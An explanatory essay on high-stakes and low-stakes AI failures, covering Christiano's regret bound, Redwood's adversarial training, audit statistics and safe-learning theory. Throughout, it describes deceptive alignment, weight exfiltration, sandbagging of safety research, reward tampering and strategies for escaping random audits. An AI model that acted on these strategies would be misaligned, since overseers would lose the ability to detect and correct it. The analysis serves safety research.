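# High-Stakes and Low-Stakes AI Failures: What Can Be Tested and What Still Rests on Worst-Case Argument

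## What high-stakes and low-stakes failures are, and where the distinction came from

AI safety researchers classify the ways an AI system could cause a catastrophe by how many actions it would take. In a high-stakes setting, one action or a few can cause a catastrophe before anyone can correct the system. In a low-stakes setting, no small number of decisions matters much, so only the system's average behaviour over a long period counts. Paul Christiano, who had run the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, made roughly this distinction in April 2021. He wanted to isolate a tractable part of the alignment problem, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want.

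Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out computer tasks by itself, to manage its servers. The agent copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) to a machine outside the company's control. This is a single action, and training the agent better afterwards will not bring the copy back. Now suppose the company uses the same agent to research how to make its successor safe. Over a year, the agent produces several thousand results, each slightly misleading because of something like a bug in the analysis code or a badly chosen comparison. No single result does much damage, but together they lead the company to release a successor that is not safe.

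Both stories are invented, but developers take the risks behind them seriously. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its list of pathways to harm includes a model that copies itself out of the company's systems and operates on its own, and "diffuse sandbagging" (deliberately poor work) on safety research. The research story is also close to current practice. Anthropic already uses Claude models to write research code and assess the alignment of newly trained models, and it names deliberate bugs and intentionally flawed experiments as the worst case.

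The two failures require different evidence. The company can learn what its typical research result is like by having experts check a random sample, provided they can tell misleading results from sound ones. A random sample of the agent's work on the servers is very weak evidence about an act the agent has not yet committed and needs to commit only once.

### Training, testing and worst-case argument

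Developers train a system by running it on many inputs, scoring its outputs, and adjusting its weights slightly each time to make high-scoring outputs more likely. They can continue this after release on the decisions the system actually faces, which is called online training. They measure the system's average-case performance by scoring it on a sample of typical inputs.

An AI system that performs well on average can still fail when its inputs change, a problem called distribution shift. For example, an agent trained only on quiet days may handle its first major outage badly because nothing in its training resembled one. The usual remedy is to retrain the agent on data from the outage, which works well enough if the company can tolerate the mistakes the agent makes in the meantime.

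A worse possibility is deceptive alignment, in which a model has harmful aims but behaves well while it believes that its developers are training or testing it. Its scores are excellent, but they don't indicate what it will do once it concludes that nobody is checking.

Partly because of cases like this, some theorists use worst-case argument instead of asking whether a training method usually works. Worst-case argument is reasoning meant to hold for every input or every model consistent with the evidence, including the most harmful. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes alternating between thinking of a method that might produce an aligned system and trying to tell a plausible story in which that method produces a system that deceives its makers and resists correction. One such story is enough for him to reject the method, even if the story is unlikely, as long as it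 contradicts nothing he knows about the world.

One of his examples starts from a simple method. Developers train an AI to predict what a set of cameras will show after each action it might take, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI then searches for plans whose videos would rate well. The failure story goes as follows:

- The AI's predictive model comes to understand the world better than the human raters do.
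- Some plans gain influence in ways that this model represents and that people cannot see.
- The AI could use such influence to tamper with the cameras and feed them a fiction.
- The fiction can look better than any future that is really available, so a search for highly rated videos settles on it.

Christiano thought something like this was pretty likely to happen eventually, though far from certain, and that was enough for him to drop the method and look for another.

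Most proposals for avoiding deception depend on what neural networks learn and how they change with scale, which researchers did not yet know in 2021. A method would avoid this dependence if no one could tell a story in which it fails. This strict standard can also speed up the work, since inventing one way for a method to fail is often easier than characterising how it behaves in practice. However, the task may be impossible, and Christiano put the chance of finding a method for which he could tell no failure story at 25 to 50%.

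Many people object that the networks in Christiano's failure stories are unrealistic. One network, for instance, simulates physics at a very low level. Christiano answers that a method which fails on simple forms of reasoning is unlikely to succeed on messier ones, since he knows of no method that is safe because of the mess. He grants that a method could pass on simple cases and fail on complex ones. He also doesn't expect a proof of safety. At best, he foresees a set of convincing arguments, plus some years in which people look for a failure story and don't find one. Experiments would still be needed to measure the method's overhead and find failures that nobody thought of. He gave about even odds that no big theoretical insight would come and that only empirical work would matter. Worst-case argument is therefore good for eliminating proposals, but a much weaker reason to trust those that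 remain.

### The definition of April 2021

Five years earlier, Christiano (2016) had addressed high-stakes failures in *Learning with catastrophes*. He defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are not willing to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. He measured the probability of a catastrophe separately from the total reward if none occurs, so that good driving the rest of the time could not offset a collision. Ordinary machine learning cannot reliably meet that standard without strong statistical assumptions, because it improves by making mistakes and even one catastrophic mistake is unacceptable.

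The 2021 definition describes the situations in which that difficulty does not arise. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This condition is demanding because it excludes, for example, situations in which AI systems could quickly corrupt their own training process or seize resources from humans. In a low-stakes situation, people would have time to gather data on such an attempt and train the behaviour away before anything irreversible happened.

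When stakes are low, distribution shift is no longer a separate problem. If the inputs change, the system does badly until retraining catches up, but the total loss stays small because each bad decision does little harm. Christiano supported this with a regret bound, a mathematical limit on how much worse a learner does in total than a chosen ideal. The remaining problem is to supply a training objective that rewards the decisions people would really want.

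Alignment researchers already used the term "outer alignment" for something close to this problem. It means finding a good objective, while "inner alignment" means making sure that the trained system robustly pursues that objective. Christiano found these terms useful for intuition but too loose for research, and he described two ways they could have misled him. He might have assumed that a model generalises correctly as long as its objective is good, and so stopped thinking about how a model gets from questions that people can evaluate to questions that they cannot, which he regards as a core difficulty. Or he might have assumed that models try to score well in training, and relied on incentives for them to make very long-term predictions, an approach he considers basically a dead end. The low-stakes setting is defined precisely enough that a theorist can check whether a proposal solves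 the problem within it.

Another reason he started with this half was that he knew how to define it, while he did not quite know how to formulate the problem of catastrophes. He also expected the work to carry over to that problem, because ruling out catastrophic acts requires a specification of what counts as one, and he thought finding it would be much like finding a good objective.

The low-stakes setting excludes the abrupt, irreversible acts found in many accounts of AI catastrophe, which raises the worry that it leaves out everything frightening about AI. Christiano replied with a thought experiment about a world with so many safeguards that any big change to infrastructure, government or people's own decisions has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. That world can still deteriorate gradually if people cannot understand what their AI systems are doing.

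Christiano told Filan in a December 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP that his default picture of failure was a world that gradually goes wrong while humans understand less and less of what is happening. He compared humanity to a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, sees nothing come of them, and never finds out whom to hold accountable. Turning back would be hard because there may be no comparably efficient alternative to the AI systems, and because by the time people are sure that things are going badly, the systems may control the means people would need to hand the work to someone else.

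The thought experiment and the interview establish that capping the harm from each decision does not cap the total. They do not show that such a drift is likely, and Christiano offered no measurement of it. The interview also raises a problem for the definition of low stakes. If a slow decline ends with AI systems in control of the means of correction, then at some point during the decline the setting stopped being low-stakes, and it was no longer safe to assume that retraining would arrive in time.

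"Low-stakes" describes a situation, so the same model can be in a low-stakes setting at one time and a high-stakes one at another. When a model drafts letters that a clerk reads before posting, a bad draft wastes a few minutes. If the same model has permission to run commands on the servers that store its weights, a single command may be enough to cause an unacceptable outcome. Slower retraining can also raise the stakes, because the system makes more decisions before anyone corrects it. Developers can therefore partly control the stakes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines a structured argument that an AI system is safe to use, relies on this. The argument covers only situations in which unacceptable outcomes take many bad actions, and the paper suggests that early advanced systems, under sufficiently careful conditions, could plausibly do useful alignment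 research within that limit.

How far such arrangements can extend depends on what the AI can do. Daniel Ziegler, then head of the adversarial training team at the research group Redwood Research, was doubtful in an interview with Filan (2022), *17 - Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. He said that a really intelligent system with basically any ability to influence the world can probably cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a small number of actions if it wants to. If he is right, researchers will soon have to address high-stakes failures, the half of the problem that Christiano had set aside.

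### Redwood Research and the two regimes

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) studied high-stakes failures experimentally in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They pointed out that most experiments on aligning AI had aimed at good average-case performance in domains where no single action is catastrophic. When they presented the work at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, they included a slide on "two regimes of AI Alignment". In the low-stakes regime, no single action is catastrophic and the aim is good average performance, while in the high-stakes regime, catastrophic outcomes are possible and the aim is to avoid worst-case failures.

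The slide's definition is slightly looser than Christiano's. If any three of a system's actions could together cause a disaster but no single action could, the situation is low-stakes by the slide's wording and high-stakes by Christiano's. Christiano's wording is safer because a system can easily take three actions between rounds of retraining.

To make the high-stakes regime testable, Ziegler and colleagues said an experiment must include a measure of average-case performance on the intended task and a notion of catastrophic failure that the system must avoid in deployment. They assumed that a review process can safely detect a catastrophe in any new example during training, but may be too expensive to run on everything later. People might closely examine a few tens of thousands of outputs in training, for instance, but could not examine hundreds of millions in deployment. Christiano's 2016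 model similarly included a judge whom the developers could consult freely in training but had no time to consult in deployment. With such reviewers, the team could pick a harmless stand-in for catastrophe (a story generator that describes an injury) and look for failures through adversarial training, which means searching for inputs on which a model fails and training it on them.

On their account, a failure can go unseen in training for two reasons. The inputs that trigger it may never have come up, because of distribution shift or an adversary, or it may occur on ordinary inputs but so rarely that no sample of realistic size contains it. In the interview with Filan, Ziegler loosely matched each reason to a strategy open to a deceptively aligned model. The model could wait for a striking sign that it has been deployed. If it found none, it could misbehave at random, at a rate low enough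 that it would probably never fail in training but high enough that it would probably fail during a much longer deployment.

Filan proposed another strategy, in which the model steers the world into a state that has never occurred before and fails only there. Ziegler agreed that this was very plausible, but said the failure occurs earlier, when the model begins to steer, and that it was up to the overseers to detect and stop that. The answer is reasonable, but it replaces a question about rare events with a question about whether people can recognise a bad action.

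Deceptive alignment also involves both kinds of problem. Ziegler called it mainly a high-stakes problem, because a model can behave perfectly under a perfect training signal and then fail in use. But he added that a poor training signal makes such a model more likely, since training doesn't push a model to change if it can fool its overseers. Filan asked whether everything would be fine once researchers had both good oversight and a low enough chance of catastrophic mistakes. Ziegler said that was the hope, at least for alignment.

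Research on how to use untrusted AI systems safely now sorts threats in the same way. Redwood Research's *How can we solve diffuse threats* contrasts diffuse threats with "concentrated" ones, in which an AI causes a catastrophe through a small number of highly incriminating actions. The phrase "highly incriminating" adds to Christiano's distinction the condition that a person who saw one of these actions would recognize what the AI was doing. Harmful actions that are few are often also easy to recognize, but either property can occur without the other.

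### Few or many actions, recognisable or not

It helps to ask separately whether a catastrophe takes few actions or many, and whether a careful reviewer who was shown one of the bad actions would recognise it as bad.

| | Catastrophe takes few actions | Catastrophe takes many actions |
|---|---|---|
| A careful reviewer would recognise a bad action | An agent copies its weights to an outside machine. The difficulty is to provoke the act in a test before it happens in use. | A coding assistant keeps making errors that a second programmer would spot. Sampling finds the errors, and retraining makes them rarer. |
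| A careful reviewer would not recognise a bad action | An agent changes a few settings and opens a security hole that no reviewer understands. Even if a test provokes the act, the reviewers approve it. | Thousands of research results are each slightly misleading. Any sample contains plenty of them, and the reviewers score them as good work. |

The coding assistant is the everyday case, and ordinary methods deal with it. The misleading research results are an example of the problem Christiano isolated in 2021, where people cannot reliably judge the AI's work. The hope is that scalable oversight will solve this by giving people methods for judging work they could not reliably judge unaided. The copied weights are an example of the problem Redwood's team studied, where the difficulty is finding such cases, which are easy to judge once found.

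An average-case result is worth more when the stakes are low than when they are high. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, explains why in its alignment team's research agenda. Learning theory usually guarantees a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small tolerated error rate, and treats the errors as if they fell at random among the inputs. The worst case for safety is a model advanced enough to choose where they fall. Suppose ε is one in a thousand and the system makes a million decisions, about a thousand of them wrong. It hardly matters which ones are wrong if each error can do only slight harm. But if one of the million decisions could be catastrophic, a model that chooses its errors can get that one wrong and still have a 99.9% success rate.

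The bottom-left cell is the awkward one, because a few harmful acts are enough and a reviewer would not recognise them. Christiano includes such a case in his camera story. The model sets some configuration files in a way that introduces vulnerabilities people cannot understand, and sends an innocuous-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. Retraining comes too late, because the harm is done within a few actions. More testing does not help either. Reviewers would approve the act every time the developers provoked it in a test environment, and if those approvals were used in training, they would teach the model to do it again. Adversarial training fails for the same reason, since it needs someone to identify which of the inputs it has found are failures.

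Redwood's assumption about reviewers excludes failures that are both rare and hard for reviewers to recognise, but the experiment could not have measured anything without it. In 2016, Christiano noted that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human judge. He concluded that the judge should be a team of humans and AI systems that is more competent than the system in training and has an adequate way of finding out what that system is doing. For these failures, the search for rare cases can begin only after someone has solved the problem of judgement well enough to catch harmful acts that a clever system has made to look harmless.

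The line between few and many is not sharp either. Redwood Research recommends a spectrum from concentrated to diffuse, and places research sabotage along much of it. Anthropic likewise lists targeted sabotage of safety research separately from diffuse sabotage. A model could slightly damage thousands of experiments, or ruin the one that a release decision depends on.

Some of these strategies need so few bad actions that a random audit would probably miss them all. Suppose an auditor checks a random 1% of actions and judges each one correctly. He would miss a strategy that takes 500 bad actions less than 1% of the time (0.99^500 ≈ 0.007), but he would miss one that takes five about 95% of the time. How few actions a strategy must take to escape depends on the share that is audited. An auditor who checked a random half would miss the five-action strategy only about 3% of the time.

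## The theoretical case that retraining suffices when stakes are low

Christiano's regret bound for low-stakes settings compares a system in online training with an aligned one, which would do what people want at every step.

### The bound and its derivation

The system receives a sequence of inputs x[1], x[2], …, x[T] and produces outputs y[1], y[2], …, y[T]. For the agent that manages a company's servers, x[t] might be an alert and y[t] the command it runs in response.

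Christiano defines the utility of an output y, U[t](y), as the total value people could expect if they made the system produce y at step t and it then behaved in an aligned way at every later step. This includes all the consequences of y, even those that take years to appear, but excludes the harm from any later bad outputs.

The argument needs two more quantities. The stakes per decision, ρ, are the largest possible difference in utility between two outputs at the same step. The latency, k, is the number of decisions the system makes before training on earlier ones takes effect, so developers can train on everything up to step t before the system makes decision t + k.

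The goal is a total loss of at most O(ρk√T) compared with an aligned system, where O means "up to a constant factor". Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero the longer the system is in use.

The derivation has four steps:

1. Let y\*[t] be the output that an aligned system would give at step t. If the system were aligned from the start, people would get U[1](y\*[1]). They actually get U[T](y[T]), and the total loss is the difference.
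2. Producing y[t] and being aligned afterwards leads to the same future as arriving at step t + 1 and being aligned from there. Therefore U[t](y[t]) = U[t+1](y\*[t+1]).
3. Because each step starts from the value at which the previous one ended, the total loss is the sum of the one-step losses U[t](y\*[t]) − U[t](y[t]).
4. Online training reduces exactly these one-step losses. Developers score each output with an estimate of its utility that is right on average, and gradient descent, the standard training procedure, adjusts the weights accordingly. Under conditions discussed below, a standard theorem limits the sum to O(ρ√T) when k = 1. Christiano worked through only that case and thought that larger k was basically the same.

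Suppose an aligned agent would produce 30 units of value over three decisions. The real agent's first decision reduces the total that an aligned agent could still achieve to 29, its second leaves that total unchanged, and its third reduces it to 27. The one-step losses are 1, 0 and 2, which add up to the 3 units lost overall.

Splitting the loss this way makes distribution shift harmless. The standard theorem holds for any sequence of inputs, even one an adversary picks, as long as some single aligned model would handle the whole sequence well. Developers therefore don't have to predict what an outage will look like, and they lose at most ρ on each decision the agent gets wrong before retraining corrects it.

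### A worked example

Ignoring the constant factor, suppose that each decision is worth 1, the worst output is 1 worse than the best (ρ = 1), and retraining takes effect after ten decisions (k = 10).

| Decisions (T) | Total value at stake | Bound on the loss (ρk√T) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% |

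After 100 decisions, the bound still allows the system to have lost all of the value, but after a million it guarantees 99% of it.

Now suppose that one of the million decisions could destroy all the value. Then ρ is 1,000,000 and the bound is 10 billion, ten thousand times the total value. The bound is still true, but it doesn't rule out losing everything. Running the system for longer doesn't help, because the bound exceeds the total value whenever one decision can destroy all of it. The developers could set that decision aside and apply the bound to the other 999,999, but the guarantee would then not cover the one decision that could destroy all the value.

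The condition is stricter than requiring that no single decision be fatal. With a million decisions and k = 10, the bound is below the total value at stake only if no decision can lose more than 100, or 0.01% of that total.

The definition of U also affects which plans count as low-stakes. A catastrophe might require 100 actions, none of which would do any harm by itself. By Christiano's measure, the first 99 don't lower U, because an aligned system would never take the last one, so the hundredth accounts for the whole loss. This makes ρ as large as the catastrophe even though the plan takes many actions, and a reward based on U gives the system no reason to avoid the first 99. Overseers could penalise those actions anyway, but only if they recognised them as preparations. Retraining deals much better with plans in which each action does a little of the damage, because each one then lowers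 the reward.

### Gradient descent has the guarantee only for convex losses

The theorem in the fourth step applies to convex losses. A loss is convex if its graph over the model's weights is shaped like a bowl, so that going downhill always leads towards the lowest point. A neural network's loss isn't shaped this way, so gradient descent can end up at weights much worse than the best ones. Christiano acknowledged that nobody can prove much of interest about gradient descent on neural networks.

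He answered that this weakness hurts aligned and unaligned models alike. If training cannot find the best network, people should compare their system with the best model training can find. Anyone proposing a satisfactory alignment method must already explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one of similar ability, and he thought this explanation would supply most of what the bound requires. He called the argument heuristic. The experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with it, and he was prepared to change his mind if other experiments contradicted it.

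A smaller gap is that the theorem compares the learner with one fixed target, while the aligned model in Christiano's argument improves along with the real model. He expected similar methods to cover a moving target. He would also have accepted a comparison with the single most capable aligned model at the end of training, though he thought this would be somewhat harder to prove.

These answers are reasonable for someone trying to divide a problem into parts, but they turn the theorem into a conjecture about neural networks. One reader objected to measuring regret against the best model that training can find, because the real alternative to deploying a model may be human staff or a different kind of software. If those would do better than that best model, low regret does little to justify deployment.

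Christiano also assumed that the system sometimes behaves randomly, which lets developers see how alternative outputs would turn out. But a capable model might avoid certain behaviour in training so that the behaviour is never reinforced, which researchers call exploration hacking. The convex theorem doesn't cover this case, because the learner it describes follows an update rule and has no aims to protect from training.

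### The objective must be right and feedback must be quick

The derivation also assumes that developers can compute U exactly, but they can't, because the best decision may depend on facts that nobody will learn for years. Christiano proposed a more modest goal, that the system do as well as an aligned model in expectation, given what people believe at the time, though not necessarily in every possible outcome.

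This handles uncertainty that makes scores too high on some decisions and too low on others, but not scores that are consistently wrong in one direction. If reviewers consistently prefer a slightly worse kind of output, training makes that output more common. The total loss then grows in proportion to the number of decisions, T, instead of √T, so the share of value lost is the same after a million decisions as after ten thousand.

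Christiano wanted to show that, when stakes are low, the main remaining difficulty is finding a good objective, which he did not claim to have solved. That difficulty is larger than it may look. An agent in continual training never has to generalize far from familiar cases, because people keep supplying scores for new ones. But those people, or whatever else produces the scores, then have to generalize to the unfamiliar cases themselves.

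Slow feedback is a problem even if the scores are perfect. The factor k in Christiano's bound is larger than it needs to be for convex losses. Developers could rotate decisions among k separate learners, so that each learner gets its feedback before its next decision. Each would face T/k decisions and lose about ρ√(T/k), for a total of about ρ√(kT). When ρ = 1 and each decision is worth 1, the share of value lost is about √(k/T), where T/k is the number of rounds of feedback.

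Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and people need a year to find out how each one turned out, so k is 365,000. Ten years of work contain 3.65 million decisions but only ten rounds of feedback. Christiano's original bound is then about 190 times the total value at stake, and the tighter bound still allows a loss of about 32% of that value. Reducing the tighter bound to 1% would take 10,000 rounds, or 10,000 years.

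Christiano's definition of low stakes excludes such slow retraining. Developers can shorten the wait by having reviewers score each decision before its outcome is known. This makes k small, but the scores are only as good as the reviewers' judgement. For work whose quality takes years to show, developers therefore have to choose between feedback that comes too late and scores that may be wrong.

### The exchange with Rohin Shah about tampering

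Another worry is that the low-stakes assumption implicitly rules out one of the main dangers. An AI system is part of the same world as the machinery that computes its reward, so it might get high scores by interfering with that machinery. Rohin Shah, who summarised Christiano's argument for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a research digest, discussed this worry with him.

Shah at first thought that other assumptions would isolate the problem just as cleanly, such as the assumption that the AI is trying to optimise the true reward function. Christiano asked what that would mean on a new kind of input, where several extensions of the reward might be reasonable. Shah had in mind a reward function that stands outside the world and gives a value to every possible state of it. He acknowledged that this assumes away all interference with the reward, but thought the low-stakes setting mostly did the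 same. That setting excludes a system that rewrites its reward directly or takes over the training process, though it still allows one that subtly changes its designers' preferences during training.

Christiano replied that low stakes is a plausible factual assumption under which the reward is protected. He saw that if the stakes depended on the training set-up, a theorist could abuse the assumption by proposing a method that makes tampering easy and then invoking the assumption to declare tampering impossible. He answered that the assumption describes the problem people face in the world, so it doesn't cover a method that creates high stakes of its own. He conceded that this defence is not completely fair, because U is defined partly by the training procedure, which leaves some room for cheating.

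Shah agreed and revised the draft opinion he planned to publish with his summary. He now wrote that the low-stakes assumption is cleaner mainly because it concerns the environment, which the designer is given, while the alternative concerns the AI system, which the designer is supposed to produce. An assumption about the environment is harder to exploit unfairly. He also liked the low-stakes assumption because the reward only has to be good enough on the examples that come up in training.

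The assumption explicitly excludes direct tampering, so developers who want to rely on the bound have to establish that their reward is protected. An agent that can edit the logs its developers use to compute its scores is not in a low-stakes setting, even if its official task is harmless. Efforts to improve training can also undermine the assumption, as another reader of the argument suspected. For example, giving an agent live access to more of a company's systems may reduce k by bringing feedback sooner, but it can raise ρ by much more.

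### Whether the low-stakes problem is already solved

A later reviewer of Christiano's argument thought the low-stakes problem had turned out to be quite easy. He didn't expect anything close to a formal proof, because of edge cases, but he thought existing techniques were good enough to "declare victory" on low-stakes alignment and that outer alignment was mostly solved. As evidence, he pointed out that accounts of AI risk had come to rely more on deceptively aligned systems that change the world abruptly.

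That last observation is weak evidence, because people may write about sudden dangers because those are easier to describe. The stronger part of his case is that current models usually do what their users want. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, agrees that most current large language models are pretty well aligned. However, its author expects overseeing systems smarter than their overseers to remain hard, because the overseers have no ground truth to check their judgements against.

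The disagreement is therefore mostly about which decisions the evidence covers. Existing techniques work well on tasks where people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Some harder tasks eventually produce a clear result, such as whether a forecast came true or a program crashed in use, and developers can train on these results if they can wait for them. But nobody knows when, or whether, it will become clear that an alignment research agenda was a good one, and experts may still disagree about it years later. On such tasks the bound depends on an objective that people do not yet know how to supply. Good behaviour on ordinary requests is evidence that retraining works when the scores are right, but researchers need separate experiments to measure how often reviewers score difficult work wrongly.

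### Learning when errors are irreversible

Computer scientists have also studied how a learner can do well when some errors are permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the basic obstacle the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It has no information about which is which, so no learning method can guarantee a good result. Theorists avoid this problem by giving the agent prior knowledge of the dangers, letting it ask for help, or assuming, as in the low-stakes case, that every error is recoverable.

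An average loss that goes to zero, the usual target in learning theory, is the wrong target if a single error can't be undone. If each of an agent's actions has a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe, its average failure rate is low, at one in a thousand, but its chance of getting through 10,000 actions is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step instead of adding up rewards. They want the total gap between the agent's chance of survival and a human mentor's to go to zero as the number of decisions grows.

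In their model, the agent can ask the mentor what to do at any step, but the share of steps on which it asks must also go to zero. It never observes how dangerous an action was, since in real life people see only whether a catastrophe happened, so it learns entirely from the mentor's answers. The agent can apply an answer to similar situations because the model assumes local generalisation, meaning that an action the mentor recommends in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, using advice from situation x′ in situation x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a constant.

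Even with this assumption, a mentor is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides situations into many sections and makes the safe action in each section independent of the others, so the agent can't use what it learns in one section to choose safely in another. With a million decisions spread evenly over 10,000 sections, an agent that asks 1,000 times never asks about at least 9,000 of them. It can only guess in those sections, and about 450,000 of its guesses are wrong. In one version of the construction, each wrong guess adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000, and together they reduce the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 0.001%.

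The positive result also assumes that the mentor follows a rule from a known set, and that this set is simple enough to learn by standard methods when no catastrophe is possible. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate rule and lowers the weight of those that conflict with the mentor's answers. It follows the rule it has picked only if the mentor has recommended the same action in a similar enough situation, and otherwise it asks. Learning limits how many mistakes the algorithm makes, and asking limits the harm from each one to L times the distance that still counts as similar. The algorithm uses a smaller distance for longer deployments, and its total risk beyond the mentor's goes to zero as deployments get longer.

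Christiano assumes that ρ is small, whereas this algorithm makes it small by handing unfamiliar decisions to a mentor. In place of low stakes, it assumes that the mentor is almost always safe, that the rule is learnable, and that the measure of similarity is reliable. The guarantee is only relative to the mentor, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no safe mentor, it may be better to avoid that application.

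The 2025 work extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward in environments where some actions cannot be undone. Plaut and colleagues compare the total reward that the agent and the mentor would each collect from the same starting point. Some earlier definitions of regret compare the two only from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent that has fallen into Hell counts as a success because all its remaining actions are equally bad. Plaut and colleagues know of no earlier guarantee that average regret vanishes in irreversible environments with infinitely many states.

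They also say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and building one remains a major open problem. The number of questions the agent asks grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions and a million decisions, this is about 530,000 questions even without the constant factors, so the agent asks about more than half of its decisions. A realistic description of a server network or a hospital patient would need far more than ten dimensions.

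Human mentors may also be too scarce to supervise every system. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing, which always gives a reward of zero. If the agent acts, it gains at most 1 but can lose any amount. It is familiar with one kind of situation in which acting earns a positive reward, and the reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar.

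An agent needs to be cautious, because one that always acts on its first input can have an infinite expected loss if extremely unfamiliar inputs are common enough. But caution can't help if every input is very unfamiliar. Suppose 1,000 inputs all lie at distance 1,000 from anything familiar, and the reward for acting can fall by 1 for each unit of distance. Acting might then gain 1 every time, or it might lose 999 every time. An agent that never acts may forgo a total of 1,000, and one that acts even once may lose 999, so every strategy risks a large loss relative to the best choice.

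Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent's average regret goes to zero if it acts only within a trusted region around the familiar case and avoids the parts where the evidence already shows harm. The proof assumes that doing nothing is always safe, which is true for a program that suggests trades but not for a car already travelling at speed. Their main result also requires every input to be drawn independently from the same fixed distribution. So without a mentor, the agent loses the protection against distribution shift that continual retraining provides when stakes are low.

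## What random testing can show about rare failures

Developers who cannot prove that a system is safe can still run it many times and count its failures. How much they learn depends mostly on how rare the failures are.

Suppose a company's programmers check 1,000 randomly chosen decisions by a coding assistant and find errors in 20. The measured error rate is 2%, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000) ≈ 0.009). The true rate is probably between 1.1% and 2.9%, which is precise enough for the company to decide whether to retrain the assistant.

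Suppose the company tests its server agent n times for a catastrophic act, such as copying its own weights, and sees none. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. Seeing no failures therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate above about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the company needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the company needs about 4.7 million in total, with no second failure.

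| True failure rate | Clean trials needed to rule out a higher rate | Chance of passing a 10,000-trial test | Expected failures in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.005% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 37% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 99% | 100 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 99.999% | 0.1 |

A system that fails once in a million decisions passes a 10,000-trial test 99% of the time, but still fails about 100 times in 100 million uses. This would be an excellent record for a coding assistant, but for an agent that might copy its weights, a single failure would be a catastrophe.

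When even one failure is unacceptable, the test has to be much larger than the deployment. If the company wants at most a 1% chance of any failure in 100 million uses, the failure rate must be below about one in 10 billion. Showing this takes about 30 billion trials without a failure, which is 300 times the number of uses. The ratio is the same for a deployment of any size.

### The assumptions behind the 3/n rule

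The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that their inputs resemble those in use, and that reviewers recognise every failure.

Trials are not independent if they share a cause of failure. A company might produce three million trials by rewording 3,000 scenarios. If the scenario alone determines whether the agent fails, the company has effectively run only 3,000 trials, and its bound is one in 1,000 instead of one in a million. Timing can also be a shared cause. If a particular news event will set off a failure, no trial run before the event will show it, and afterwards every copy of the model may fail at once. Errors that would be harmless one at a time can then add up to a high-stakes failure.

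The second assumption fails under distribution shift, including when a deceptively aligned model misbehaves only after detecting a sign that it is in real use. If the model instead misbehaves at random, the 3/n rule applies, and the only difficulty is running enough trials.

The third assumption fails when reviewers can't recognise failures, whether those failures take few actions or many. If reviewers recognise a share d of failures, n trials with no recognised failures limit the true rate to about 3/(dn). If they recognise one failure in ten, three million such trials show only that the rate is below one in 100,000. If they recognise none, the trials put no limit on the rate. Similarly, reviewers who catch a tenth of misleading research results will measure a rate of 2% when the true rate is 20%. Checking more results makes that estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 20%.

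### Reliability targets in aviation and software

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite the best-known target, which is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation for civil transport aircraft. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft contains many critical systems.

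Nobody measures this rate before an aircraft enters service. By the 3/n rule, a test would take three billion flight hours without a failure, or more than 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. Engineers instead argue that an aircraft meets the rate, using the measured reliability of individual parts and a model of how the parts work together. This works for parts that wear out, but software fails because of mistakes in its design, and the target that Littlewood and Strigini cite explicitly excluded software faults.

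In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software to a similar standard, assuming a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bug fixes. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program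 less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except another long run without failures.

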